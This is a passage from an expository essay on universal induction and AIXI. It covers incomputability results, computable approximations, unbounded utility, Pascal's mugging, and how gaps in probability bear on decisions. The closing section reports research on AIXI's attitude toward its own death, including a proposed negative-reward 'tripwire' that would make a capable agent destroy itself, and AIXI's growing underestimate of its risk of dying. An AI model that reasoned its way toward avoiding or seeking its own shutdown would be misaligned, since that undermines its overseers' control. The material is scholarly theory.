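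But the walker needs the probability of rain given the weather so far, which is one such total divided by another, rather than M(x) itself. Newly found programs can raise the numerator, the denominator or both, so the ratio can move either way. Suppose the search has found a total of 0.04 for the weather so far, including 0.01 for the same weather followed by rain. The forecast is 25%, and she should take the umbrella. Then the search finds programs that add 0.06 to the first total and predict a dry day. The forecast drops to 10%, and sunglasses become the better choice. Another discovery adds 0.01 to both totals, which raises the forecast to 18% and makes the umbrella the better choice again.

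Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, prove that no program can approximate these conditional probabilities from below. They use the town where the evening's weather always repeats the morning's, a rule that unnormalised M can fail to learn. One hypothesis copies M's forecasts for the mornings and is certain that each evening will match. If a program could approximate M's forecasts from below, it could approximate this hypothesis from below too, so M would dominate the hypothesis. The product of M's probabilities for the evenings would then stay above some positive constant. But for some sequences of weather, those probabilities keep falling short of 1 by a fixed amount, which drives the product to zero.

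Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof that goes back to Putnam's original version of the argument. If a program could approximate M's forecasts from below, it could confirm in a finite time that a forecast was above 50%. We could then construct a weather sequence in which it rains every day until the program confirms that M's chance of rain the next day is above 50%. This must happen eventually, because M learns unbroken rain. The next day is dry, then rain returns until the program confirms another such forecast, and so on forever. This sequence is computable, so M should learn it. But M gives rain a chance above 50% before each of infinitely many dry days, so no such program can exist.

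### How incomputable each part is

The forecasts are still limit computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on them. No program can do this for objects beyond this level unless it can consult a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any given program will ever stop. The table gives the results that Leike and Hutter collect and prove.

| Object | How a program can approach it | What no program can do |
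|---|---|---|
| The prior M(x) | From below | Compute it |
| Its conditional probabilities | By guesses that eventually settle | Approximate them from one side only |
| Normalised M, with or without conditions | By guesses that eventually settle | Approximate it from one side only |
| AIXI | By guesses that eventually settle, given a halting oracle | Compute it |
| AIXI allowed a small error | By guesses that eventually settle | Compute it, on some reference machines |

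The entries for AIXI apply to a finite lifetime, or to an infinite one if rewards count even in histories that come to an end. Hutter's original definition for an infinite lifetime excludes those rewards. On some reference machines, that version of AIXI is not limit computable, even if a small error is allowed.

Exact AIXI is harder to compute than its own forecasts because actions can tie in value. If two actions have different values, good enough estimates will eventually show which is better. If the values are equal, the estimates may keep switching order forever, and no finite amount of checking can confirm the tie. An agent that accepts any action within ε of the best doesn't need to detect ties, and Leike and Hutter show that ε can shrink to zero over time at any computable rate.

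The agent is still not computable if it only has to come close to the best value. On one universal machine that Leike and Hutter construct, the agent may have to choose between an action that gives a reward of 1/2 at every step and another that gives 1 if a certain program eventually stops and 0 if it doesn't. The two actions differ in value by at least 1/8, so an agent that always came within 1/9 of the best value would have to determine which programs stop, which no algorithm can do. The universal prior causes this problem. If the agent knew its environment, and that environment was computable and certain to continue, it could compute a policy as close to the best as it liked, provided it also discounted rewards in a computable way.

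Putnam also wanted inductive logic to cover scientific laws, and this makes the problem worse. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, study probabilities for statements in a language that includes arithmetic. A well-known framework, published by Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir in 1982, gives probability 1 to every arithmetical truth. Alfred Tarski had proved that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true statements of arithmetic. But if arithmetic could define the probabilities, "has probability 1" would be such a formula. These probabilities are therefore beyond the reach of any finite number of halting oracles stacked on one another. Mercier and colleagues bring them back within reach by relying on what arithmetic can prove instead of what is true, but even then they are not computable. (Logical induction stays computable by letting its probabilities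 for such statements become consistent only in the limit.)

### Deciding by a deadline

Leike and Hutter compare a program for a limit-computable quantity to an "anytime algorithm", which the user can interrupt at any time to get a preliminary answer. They consider limit computability the minimum an ideal must offer to guide practice. But while a program that calculates π can also report how many of its digits are correct, this one can't indicate how far its answer may be from the true value. When the walker leaves the house at eight, it may show 10%, as it has since midnight, when the true value is 25%.

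She needs a rule for when to stop, and Sterkenburg points out that the rule is either computable or not. "Stop after ten minutes" is computable, and so is "stop once the forecast has stayed the same for an hour". With any such rule, the whole procedure becomes a computable forecaster, and Putnam's recipe produces weather that defeats it. If the rule is not computable, she cannot follow it. Counting every limit-computable forecaster as a possible method and looking for the best one does not help either, because with a halting oracle Putnam's argument also defeats each of them.

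This is less alarming for weather forecasting than it sounds. To defeat her forecaster, the weather would have to depend every day on the result of her ten-minute calculation, and there is no reason to expect that. A commercial rival with a copy of her program and a slightly faster computer might make its actions depend on that result. Putnam's argument removes a guarantee, and how much that matters to her depends on whether anything in her environment is predicting her.

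### What the approximations give up

Hutter designed a computable agent, AIXItl, in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. It considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t computing steps per decision. Each program must output an action and a rating, which is an estimate of future reward. Before it starts acting, AIXItl searches all proofs up to a fixed length and keeps the programs whose ratings are proven never to be too high. At each decision, it runs these programs and takes the action with the highest rating.

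By this measure, AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the limits whose ratings have a short enough proof. It excludes programs without such a proof, even excellent ones. It is also impractically slow, since each decision takes on the order of t × 2^l steps. With l = 100 and t = 1, a computer performing a billion billion steps per second would need about 40,000 years to make one decision.

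The speed prior, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002, gives less weight to programs that take a long time to run. In 2016 Daniel Filan, Leike and Hutter studied a version that divides each program's weight by its running time:

S(x) = Σ 2^(−length) / time

If a program of K bits prints the first n symbols of the data within n^k steps, S gives those symbols a probability of at least 2^(−K)/n^k. Each mistake at least halves the probability, so there are at most K + k log₂ n mistakes in the first n predictions. For a 20-bit program that takes n² steps, the limit is about 60 mistakes in the first million predictions, compared with 20 for the universal prior. Unlike the universal prior's limit, this one grows with the length of the data, but very slowly. Filan and his co-authors prove a similar loss bound for data that involve chance, provided a program can estimate the true probabilities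 in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n).

S is computable, but the known method takes doubly exponential time. No polynomial-time method can exist, by Putnam's argument applied to running time. If S ran in polynomial time, so would the procedure that generates data to defeat it. S would then make a mistake at every step, far exceeding the bound of K + k log₂ n.

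Joel Veness and colleagues gave up much more generality in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011) and got an agent that runs on an ordinary computer. It predicts using context tree weighting, a method from data compression. Each hypothesis is a tree that distinguishes contexts using at most the last D bits and gives each context its own probability that the next bit is 1. If 1 means rain, a tree of depth one might give a 60% chance of rain after a rainy day and 10% after a dry day. The method is a true Bayesian mixture that favours smaller trees. When D is 5, it covers 458,330 tree shapes but updates them all by adjusting only six nodes per bit.

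To choose actions, the agent samples possible futures from this mixture instead of adding up all of them. It samples more often from actions that have done well or that it has rarely tried. Veness and colleagues tested the agent, without telling it the rules, on small mazes, tic-tac-toe, rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent, a three-card version of poker, and a Pac-Man game in which it saw only part of the board. With enough experience, it came close to the best possible score in the small games. In Pac-Man, it learned to find food and avoid ghosts, but it had not learned to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

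The tree mixture would have satisfied Carnap better than Putnam. As Sterkenburg recounts, Putnam insisted that an adequate method should be able to learn that the prime-numbered positions in a sequence are red. Carnap answered that no physicist would take such a law seriously, and that he himself would consider only laws in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of its predecessors. Context trees express laws of this kind, but no tree of limited depth can express the law about primes. The mixture keeps the dominance property and the loss bounds for prediction within its class, but it may never learn a pattern outside that class, even one that a single line of code can generate.

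One way to approximate the mixture without listing hypotheses is to train a neural network. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues ran random, time-limited programs on a universal machine and trained networks to predict the output one symbol at a time. The forecast with the lowest expected logarithmic loss is the conditional probability under the source of the data. Here the source is a time-limited version of M, so a perfectly trained network would reproduce that version's forecasts. The researchers concluded that such data are useful for training and can teach networks general prediction strategies.

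A real network isn't perfectly trained, and nobody can check its forecasts against M's. Li and Teng's later theorem is a reason for caution, because a small average error doesn't rule out large errors in the one environment where the walker lives.

### Neth's dilemma

In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) argues that two defenses of universal induction are incompatible. The first is that although forecasts depend on the programming language, different universal priors converge as data accumulate. The second is that people can use approximations, since the forecasts themselves are incomputable. Neth argues that computable approximations need not converge to one another, so a defender who relies on them can't also use the first defense.

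Universal priors assign probability zero to the same events, so their forecasts converge with probability 1 by the Blackwell–Dubins theorem. But each computable approximation assigns probability zero to the sequence constructed against it by Putnam's method, and another approximation may assign that sequence a positive probability. The theorem then no longer applies in both directions, and the two approximations' forecasts may never converge.

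For example, suppose one walker forecasts the alternating weather using (r + 1)/(n + 2), as in the table above. Her neighbour gives half his weight to her forecasts and half to the hypothesis that dry and wet days alternate. After ten days of alternating weather, his odds in favour of alternation are 2,772 to 1, and his forecasts are almost perfect, while hers stay just below 50%. She carries an umbrella every day, at an average loss of 0.20. He soon carries one only on wet days, at an average loss of 0.15, and this difference persists.

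If someone asks whether the pattern will continue forever, she always answers 0%, while his answer approaches 100%. Their disagreement is an example of a general result that Neth cites, a theorem published by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart in 2018. If one person gives a positive probability to something that another rules out, the first must also give a positive probability to their ending up in total disagreement after seeing the same evidence. Here the neighbour gives that disagreement a probability of 1/2 from the beginning.

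Requiring all acceptable approximations to agree on what has probability zero would mean the method was no longer open to every computable pattern. Every computable forecaster rules out some computable sequence, so the approximations would all have to rule out the same ones in advance. Finding the one correct programming language would not single out one approximation either, since there are many ways to approximate the same prior.

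Neth considers a defender who says that M is her real prior and that she uses the approximation only to report it, as she might use a pocket calculator to report a square root. He grants that this would solve the problem if a person or machine could have an incomputable prior. He doubts that either could, because it seems that a physical system can represent and act on only a computable one.

The dilemma is sound, but it concerns what the defender can guarantee. The predictions of two approximations will converge if both give the true hypothesis a positive weight, whatever languages they came from. For example, two context-tree mixtures with different weights would converge on the same forecasts for a town where rain follows rain. The dilemma is a problem when the truth may lie outside one of the approximations, because the choice of approximation is then an assumption about the world that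 more data may never correct.

### A gold standard?

Solomonoff thought the theory was worth having even though it is incomputable. In 1997 he called algorithmic probability "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems". On this view, M is like other ideals of rationality in that nobody attains it, but people can get closer by allowing longer programs and more computing time. In the limit, they would recover M exactly.

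Sterkenburg replies that being an approximation to M means very little. For any computable method, however poor, one can design a universal machine on which that method is the only program that produces anything within the limits on length and time. The method then counts as a bounded version of Solomonoff induction on that machine. This is true even of the method used by the walker who can't see that dry and wet days alternate.

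Sterkenburg also thinks the ideal offers little guidance. It does not determine which universal prior to approximate. Its distinctive virtue is that it learns every computable pattern, but no approximation does this, so that virtue can't be a reason to prefer one approximation to another. The theory's remaining advice is to include as many hypotheses as possible, and little of the mathematics is needed to support that. He would rather researchers examine the assumptions behind their own methods.

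Sterkenburg applies this to a 2025 finding by Chris Mingard and colleagues that neural networks with random settings favour functions that a standard compression algorithm can describe briefly. They noted a resemblance to Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg thinks the interesting discovery is the particular bias and its fit with real data, and that calling the bias a stand-in for the universal prior explains nothing further.

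His objection succeeds against anyone who does not specify the machine. Once someone fixes an ordinary programming language, however, M can be used to identify some bad forecasters, even though nobody can compute it. M's total logarithmic loss is at most the length in bits of any program that prints the data. If a 50-bit program prints the alternating weather, M's loss over a thousand days of it is at most 50 bits. The walker's is about 1,005 bits, so she can be sure that her forecasts were much worse than M's. If she finds no short program, she cannot tell whether she is doing as well as M or has overlooked a pattern. This test also works only after the weather has come, which is too late for a decision she can make only once.

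## Does expected utility exist if utility has no upper limit?

Even if some device gave the walker the exact forecasts of the universal mixture, she might still be unable to calculate an expected utility. All her losses so far have had an upper limit, as Hutter's theorems require, and a weighted average of numbers between 0 and 1 always exists. But if she cares about something that can grow without limit, such as how many people live happy lives, the average may not exist.

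The trouble is that a short program can produce an enormous number. In Donald Knuth's arrow notation, 3↑3 is 3³, or 27. Two arrows stand for repeated exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987. With three arrows, 3↑↑↑3 is an exponent tower of about 7.6 trillion threes. Another arrow adds only a few bits to the program, and each bit halves the hypothesis's weight, so the number grows far faster than the weight shrinks.

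### A sum that never settles

*The trouble with unbounded utility functions*, a set of working notes, shows how this affects a user of universal induction. For every positive integer m, there is a world whose program reproduces everything the user has observed so far and then runs a happy human life m times. The program is about C + log₂ m bits long, where C is the same for every m, so the world's weight is about 2^(−C)/m. If a happy life has a utility of 1, each world contributes about m × 2^(−C)/m = 2^(−C) to her expected utility. There are infinitely many such worlds, so the total is infinite.

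The weight 1/m is slightly too large, because weights of that size would add up to infinity. A self-delimiting program needs some extra bits to mark where m ends, which lowers the weight to about 2^(−C)/(m(log₂ m)²). World m then contributes about 2^(−C)/(log₂ m)². These contributions shrink, but too slowly for their sum to be finite. The first million add up to at least 2,500 × 2^(−C), and the first billion to more than a million × 2^(−C). A long record of past weather makes 2^(−C) extremely small, but multiplying an infinite sum by a fixed fraction doesn't make it finite. In the notes, world m actually runs the happy life m↑↑↑m times, so the contributions grow instead of shrinking.

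### De Blanc's theorems

The same thing happens with any unbounded utility that a program can calculate, as de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved. In his setting, an agent feeds whole numbers into an unknown environment and gets whole numbers back. It has tried finitely many inputs and is considering a new one, k. The expected utility of k is

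EU(k) = Σ p(f) · U(f(k))

where the sum runs over the hypotheses f that agree with the results so far, and p(f) is the probability of f.

De Blanc makes two assumptions:

- Every computable function that agrees with the results has a positive probability. The probabilities need not be computable, but a program must be able to give a positive lower limit for each one. The universal prior meets this condition, because any program for a hypothesis gives a lower limit on its weight.
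- The utility function is unbounded, and its size |U| is always at least as large as some computable function that is also unbounded.

The proof starts with a function that outgrows every computable one. Number all the programs, and let B(x) be the largest output that any program numbered up to x gives on input k, ignoring programs that never finish. Suppose a computable function stayed at or above B from some point on. Adding a constant would give a computable function F that is above B everywhere. But by Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can use its own number, so some program, numbered s, outputs F(s) on input k. Then B(s) is at least F(s), which contradicts F being above B everywhere. B is related to the Busy Beaver numbers, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962.

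De Blanc then builds hypotheses that fit all past data. For each program n, the hypothesis G(n) returns the recorded result for any input the agent has already tried. For any other input, it runs program n on k and searches for an outcome whose utility is at least as large as program n's output. If program n halts, the search always ends, because the utilities have no upper limit.

It remains to compare the utilities of these hypotheses with their probabilities. Let q(j) be a computable, non-decreasing function that is at least 1/p for every hypothesis in the family from G(0) to G(j). Since B outgrows every computable function, B(j) is greater than q(j) for infinitely many j. For each such j, let u be the program that produced B(j). Then

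|utility of k under G(u)| ≥ B(j) ≥ q(j) ≥ 1/p(G(u))

so this hypothesis contributes a term of size at least 1. The series has infinitely many such terms, and a series can converge only if its terms shrink to zero.

The expected utility of a bounded utility function always converges. So under de Blanc's assumptions, a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

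*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to agents like AIXI, which act and observe repeatedly. Utility here depends on the whole infinite sequence of percepts. Suppose a program can sometimes compute a lower bound on a sequence's utility from the beginning of the sequence, and these bounds have no upper limit. Then the expected utility of every policy is either +∞ or undefined. If utility is unbounded below in the same way, expected utility is −∞ or undefined, and if both conditions hold, it is undefined.

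If the walker subtracts one option's utility from the other's, world by world, the environments in this proof cancel out because they ignore what the agent does. But the class also contains worlds that give her a vast utility if she takes the umbrella and an ordinary one if she wears sunglasses. De Blanc's construction works for these worlds too, so the differences still include infinitely many terms of size at least 1.

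### Why more data doesn't help

More weather data could help the walker overcome a bad choice of programming language, but it can't solve this problem, because the troublesome hypotheses gave probability 1 to all the data she has seen. Updating divides the prior weight of such a hypothesis by the mixture's probability for the data, which is at most 1, so the weight never falls.

For example, the dry hypothesis gives a probability of about 0.00036 to a particular run of 40 days with two days of rain. A world with those 40 days written into its program gives them a probability of 1, so the evidence multiplies that world's odds relative to the dry hypothesis by about 2,800. The weather on the 41st day rules out many such worlds, but infinitely many others also have the right weather for that day.

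Her forecasts remain sound despite these worlds. Yudkowsky (2013) points out in *Pascal's Muggle* that no hypothesis can give an observation a probability above 1, so a hypothesis with a tiny weight has a tiny effect on the forecast. When utility is unbounded, the hypothesis's effect on expected utility has no such limit.

### Pascal's mugging

Vast utilities can also dominate a decision when the sum is finite. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. A program for a world with such powers would be long, so the threat has a very low prior probability, but not nearly as low as one in 3↑↑↑↑3. Multiplying that probability by the number of deaths gives an expected loss far greater than the loss of five dollars.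 Yudkowsky worried that an AI using a bounded form of Solomonoff induction would pay, since it would have no instinct to dismiss the threat as absurd.

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) replaces the threat with an offer and uses smaller numbers. Blaise Pascal's utility is unbounded and proportional to his number of happy days, and he rejects both risk aversion and discounting the future. He has 10 livres in his wallet, worth one happy day to him. A mugger who has forgotten his gun claims to have magic powers and promises to repay him the next day with 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal puts the probability that the mugger can and will do so at one in 10 quadrillion. He therefore expects to gain 100 happy days in exchange for one, and hands over the wallet.

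The universal prior gives some protection against promises of this size. The mugger promises Pascal 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) days, and any hypothesis of more than 60 bits has a weight below 10^(−18), which is enough to cancel the promise. Yudkowsky extends the calculation to a googol, or 10^100, lives. The mugger's story must then be more than about 332 bits long to cancel the promise, which is plausible for a world with its own laws of physics and a being who can intervene in ours. A googolplex is 10 to the power of a googol, so cancelling a promise of that many lives would take more than a googol bits, and no one could argue that the story is that complicated. The problem therefore begins with numbers built by at least two rounds of exponentiation. Ordinary disaster risks need not involve such numbers, and Yudkowsky objects to people using the name "Pascal's mugging" for any gamble with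 high stakes.

Yudkowsky argues that the chance of the mugger doing the opposite of what he promises would cancel the chance of him keeping his promise only if the two were almost exactly equal. With 3↑↑↑3 lives at stake, the slightest difference in probability would determine the decision, and the mugger's statement that he will save people rather than kill them is at least some evidence that he will.

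### Changing the probabilities

The economist Robin Hanson suggested giving a low prior probability to being able to affect a great many people. If X people exist, only a few of them can control what happens to all X. Yudkowsky puts the chance that a randomly chosen person has this power at no more than about 100/X. The expected number of lives affected is then at most about 100, whatever number the mugger names.

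This "leverage penalty" alone does not guarantee a finite sum, because separate worlds with X people, X + 1 people and so on could each contribute 100. Yudkowsky therefore combines it with the usual complexity penalty. A world that takes K bits to describe then contributes at most 100 × 2^(−K), and since the weights 2^(−K) add up to no more than 1, the sum is at most 100.

The drawback is that some truths become almost impossible to learn. In Yudkowsky's story, the mugger tears open the sky to prove his powers, but his victim still refuses to believe that a googolplex lives are at stake. Overcoming such a small prior would take more than a googol bits of evidence, far more than any human could receive. The victim would also have to reject a simple physical theory that fits every observation if it implied that humanity could have a googolplex descendants. Smaller stakes don't cause this difficulty.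 Yudkowsky estimates a prior of 10^(−68) for being among the humans whose actions determine the fate of 10^80 future lives, and about 226 bits of evidence would overcome it.

Yudkowsky later noticed that the victim may still pay. If the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely when the mugger is honest, the expected benefit rises to about a billion lives, so the victim hands over five dollars while almost certain that it will do no good. He found this suspicious, but he knew of no better proposal and described the problem as wide open.

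De Blanc's first theorem shows that an unbounded computable utility has no convergent expectation if every computable world keeps a positive probability with a computable lower limit. A successful penalty must therefore push some probabilities below any such limit, which weakens the guarantees for prediction. Lowering a world's weight from 2^(−K) to 2^(−K)/X raises the limit on mistakes in that world from K to K + log₂ X, so the walker would learn most slowly in the worlds where her decisions mattered most. For 10^80 people the limit rises by 266 mistakes, and for a googolplex it rises by more than a googol.

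Yudkowsky also considered penalising programs that need a lot of time or memory. The speed prior penalises running time, and if running m lives takes at least m steps, dividing by the running time cancels the factor of m. He called such a penalty "a hack" and doubted that it was true. The penalty would favour a universe in which the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop, since that takes much less computation than real galaxies.

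One could also exclude some hypotheses entirely, as de Blanc suggests. Excluding every world with more than some fixed number of lives makes the sum finite, but if the true world is larger than that, an agent could never learn this from any evidence. Limiting program length also makes the sum finite, but it doesn't stop the mugger, because a fairly short program can still run a world with 3↑↑↑3 lives.

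### Ignoring small probabilities

In 1714 Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed treating very small probabilities as zero. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, explain why this doesn't work as stated. Any outcome can be divided into many slightly different ones, each improbable enough to ignore. If each day independently has a 50% chance of rain, every exact sequence of wet and dry days over a month has a probability of about one in a billion, so someone who ignored probabilities that small would ignore every way the month could go.

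Beckstead and Thomas's improved version ranks the outcomes from worst to best and sets aside the two ends, using them only to break ties. This would keep the expected utility finite, because the remaining outcomes include a worst and a best. But it makes tiny differences near the threshold matter far too much. Suppose one option would create 10^80 lives with a probability just below the threshold, and another would create a single life with a probability just above it. The rule doesn't prefer the first option, however close the two probabilities are. A bet just above the threshold also remains acceptable if the prize is large enough, although it is hardly more sensible than one just below.

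The threshold is also hard to choose. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* tries to derive it from an assumption behind expected-utility theory but concedes that some arbitrariness remains. Under universal induction, the choice of reference machine adds to that arbitrariness. With a threshold of 2^(−40), a mugger's world that takes 35 bits to describe in one language and 45 in another would count only in the first. If that world matches the predictions of ordinary physics until the mugger pays, no earlier observation can settle whether it should count.

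### Changing the utilities

De Blanc's theorems don't cover every unbounded utility function. One exception he gives is a utility equal to the Kolmogorov complexity of the agent's percepts, which is unbounded but has no unbounded computable function below it. He claims that its expected value is finite, which is true for his sample prior, where the i-th program has a weight proportional to 2^(−i), but false for the universal weights 2^(−K). Under the universal weights, most numbers n have a complexity of at least about log₂ n and a weight at least on the order of 1/(n(log₂ n)²). Each of them therefore adds at least on the order of 1/(n log₂ n) to the expected value, and these terms sum to infinity.

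An incomputable utility that grows slowly enough would still have a finite expectation. But nobody could calculate such a utility, and there is no reason to think it would match what anyone cares about. For example, an agent that valued complexity would want to look at random noise.

Discounting future rewards keeps AIXI's expected utility finite, but only because each reward is at most 1. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the total can't exceed 100. If a single day's reward had no limit, a mugger could promise an enormous reward for tomorrow, as Bostrom's does, and discounting would barely reduce it. Discounting also raises a moral problem when the rewards are lives, because at 0.99 per day, saving a life a year from now counts for less than 3% as much as saving one today.

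That leaves the option of bounding utility itself, above and below, which de Blanc suggests may be the simplest solution. The foundations of expected-utility theory give it some support. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms allow unbounded utilities, but *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* points out that some infinite lotteries then have no defined value. Leonard Savage's axioms, which yield probabilities and utilities together, imply that utility is bounded. *Utility need not be bounded* proposes weaker axioms that permit unbounded utilities, so anyone willing to give up part of Savage's system can avoid this conclusion. Sunehag and Hutter's derivation of expected utility doesn't cover unbounded utilities.

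### The price of a limit

Beckstead and Thomas illustrate the drawback of limiting utility with a story about a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only 0.1%. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket gives 10^50,000 years, but the chance that it works is less than one in 10^21.

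Anyone who considers every exchange an improvement, and accepts that "better than" is transitive, must prefer the last ticket to the first. Beckstead and Thomas call such preferences reckless. Someone who at some point refuses an exchange, however much larger the next prize is, has timid preferences. Under expected-utility theory, preferences are reckless exactly when utility has no upper limit, so a user of universal induction who accepts a limit must have timid preferences.

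Timidity has strange effects when outcomes are already good. Suppose ten billion extra years of happy life bring someone very close to the limit. She can choose between two bets on a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | 10^10 happy years | One hour of misery |
| Second bet | 10^80 happy years | One hour and one second of misery |

She prefers the first bet, because the extra 70 orders of magnitude are worth less to her than avoiding one more second of misery.

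A limit can also make her decisions depend on distant events that she can't affect. In another of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, the people of a utopia believe their past was as good as their present, but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible history. Suppose that n good lives in all of history have a utility of n/(n + 1,000), which never reaches 1. If there have been a billion good lives, adding another million raises utility by about one billionth. If the conspiracy is real and there have been only a thousand, adding ten raises it by about 0.0025. Even if the chance of a conspiracy is one in a million, an act that adds ten lives only if the conspiracy is real has about two and a half times the expected utility of an act that adds a million only if it isn't. The limit was supposed to stop remote possibilities from dominating decisions, but here it makes a remote possibility dominate.

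Wilkinson (2022), in *In defense of fanaticism*, considers such costs so serious that he accepts recklessness, which he calls fanaticism. He argues that people who reject it must let their choices depend on events that those choices don't affect, even events as remote as those in ancient Egypt. They will also often fail to rank options the way they already know they would if they learned more.

### The price of having no limit

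Recklessness breaks some very plausible rules as well. The St Petersburg gamble gives 2 units of utility with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each possible prize contributes 1 to the expected utility, which is therefore infinite. The gamble is then better than any prize it could give, even though the player will get one of those prizes. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every reckless theory has a similar problem, even if it doesn't use expected utility.

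*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs, 2020) shows that such preferences lead to bad decisions, such as paying to avoid information. Suppose the walker holds one St Petersburg ticket and can swap it for another, on a separate draw, for a fee of 100 units. Before the draw, she has no reason to swap. But once she hears what her ticket has won, she will pay the fee, since the other ticket is better than any finite prize. She can foresee that hearing the result will leave her with an equally good ticket and 100 units less, so she would pay something not to hear it.

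This example weakens one of Wilkinson's arguments. He criticises opponents of fanaticism for not ranking options as they know they would after learning more, but the walker with unbounded utility fails in the same way. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) finds neither that argument nor Beckstead and Thomas's argument from distant events persuasive. Wilkinson (2023) defends the argument from ancient Egypt against such objections in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities, and they discuss how far this would help him avoid being mugged again.

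Whether or not fanaticism is reasonable, a fanatic can't simply apply the expected-utility formula to the universal mixture. When a gamble has finitely many outcomes, an agent with unbounded utility can still rank the options, even if the top-ranked one is to pay Pascal's mugger. Under a universal prior, every option has infinitely many possible outcomes, and de Blanc's theorems imply that a fanatic with a computable utility function has no finite expected utilities to compare. Bounding utility lets a user of universal induction keep both the full class of hypotheses and the ordinary formula, which is a strong reason to accept the drawbacks of a bound.

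She must still decide how high the limit should be. If utility runs from 0 to L, a world of K bits can change an option's expected utility by at most L × 2^(−K), before any evidence shifts that world's weight. If the five dollars have a utility of 1 and L is 10^100, a single world of up to 332 bits could outweigh the money, so the mugger may still succeed. If L is a million, only worlds of fewer than 20 bits could outweigh it. But with so low a limit, she would much sooner reach the point where further benefits hardly count.

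## What should be done with missing probability, and what is utility about?

A limit on utility keeps expected utility finite, but the calculation is still incomplete because the universal prior's predicted probabilities add up to less than one. Suppose the mixture gives a 5% chance of rain and an 85% chance of a dry day. The remaining 10% is assigned to neither outcome. The walker needs a rule for handling it, and that rule can determine whether she takes the umbrella.

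### Why some of the probability is missing

M(x) is the probability that the output of a random program begins with x. Some of those programs print x and then halt, and others go on computing forever without printing another symbol. They count towards M(x) but not towards M(xa) for any next symbol a, so the difference

M(x) − Σ M(xa)

is greater than zero. Dividing it by M(x) gives the missing 10% in the walker's forecast.

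She would like to throw these programs out, but nobody can reliably tell a program that has stopped for good from one that is slow. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that no algorithm can determine which programs compute proper probability distributions. A halting oracle could determine whether a program will print one more symbol, but a program that prints forever has to pass that test infinitely many times. Leike and Hutter describe a mixture that leaves out every program whose output ends. Its forecasts add up to one, but its definition takes a limit over longer and longer continuations of x, so the walker can't use it to filter the programs herself.

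The gap closes with experience if the true distribution μ is computable and has no gap of its own. When the mixture leaves a share m of the probability unassigned, the divergence d_t is at least −ln(1 − m), which is at least m. The expected total of the missing probability over all time is therefore at most K(μ) ln 2, or 13.9 if K(μ) is 20 bits. So the rule for the gap matters most early on and for actions the agent has never tried.

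### One morning under three rules

The walker could treat the missing probability as the probability that she ceases to exist. She could rescale the other probabilities to add up to one. Or she could treat the missing probability as ignorance about the weather and prepare for the worst. To compare these rules, we can convert Hutter's losses into utilities by subtracting them from 1. The umbrella then has utility 0.9 on a dry day and 0.7 in rain, while sunglasses have utility 1 on a dry day and 0 in rain.

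| Rule for the missing 10% | Umbrella | Sunglasses | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ending, with utility 0 | 0.80 | 0.85 | Sunglasses |
| Rescaling | 0.889 | 0.944 | Sunglasses |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst | 0.87 | 0.85 | Umbrella |

Rescaling raises the chance of rain only to 5.6%. If she assumes the worst, the whole missing 10% counts as rain, which brings the chance to 15%, above her threshold of 1/8. Ending and rescaling agree here because the gap is the same size whatever she wears. They can disagree when her choice affects how likely the observations are to stop.

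### The gap as death

An agent like AIXI bases each action on a history that ends with a percept, so if no percept arrives, the interaction ends. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call this death and prove that the agent behaves exactly as if it had entered a state with a reward of 0 forever. The zero follows from the formula for expected reward, in which a future that never happens adds nothing to the sum.

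Subtracting the same number from every reward normally changes no decision, but here it can make a cautious agent suicidal. If rewards run from 0 to 1, death is the worst outcome, and an agent that knows its environment avoids any action certain to kill it, as long as some alternative is worth more than zero. If all rewards are negative, the same agent takes a fatal action whenever it has one. For example, subtracting 1 from a canteen meal worth 0.6 makes it worth −0.4, so a hundred such meals are worse than none. Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use negative rewards as a tripwire, so that an AI would destroy itself once it became capable enough, though they concede that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous.

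An agent that doesn't know its environment also comes to underestimate its risk of dying as it survives. Suppose every step carries a 1% risk of death, whatever the agent does. The mixture also contains a safe version of this environment, with the same forecasts rescaled to add up to one. Each step the agent survives is slightly more probable in the safe version, so after 1,000 steps the odds have moved in that version's favour by a factor of about 23,000. Only death could move them back, and the agent can't observe its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, on the path it actually follows, goes to zero even if the true environment is risky. AIXI will therefore give up less and less to avoid a danger that may be as large as ever. It can still assign a high risk of death to actions it avoids, since an agent that never jumps off a cliff gets no evidence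 that the fall is harmless.

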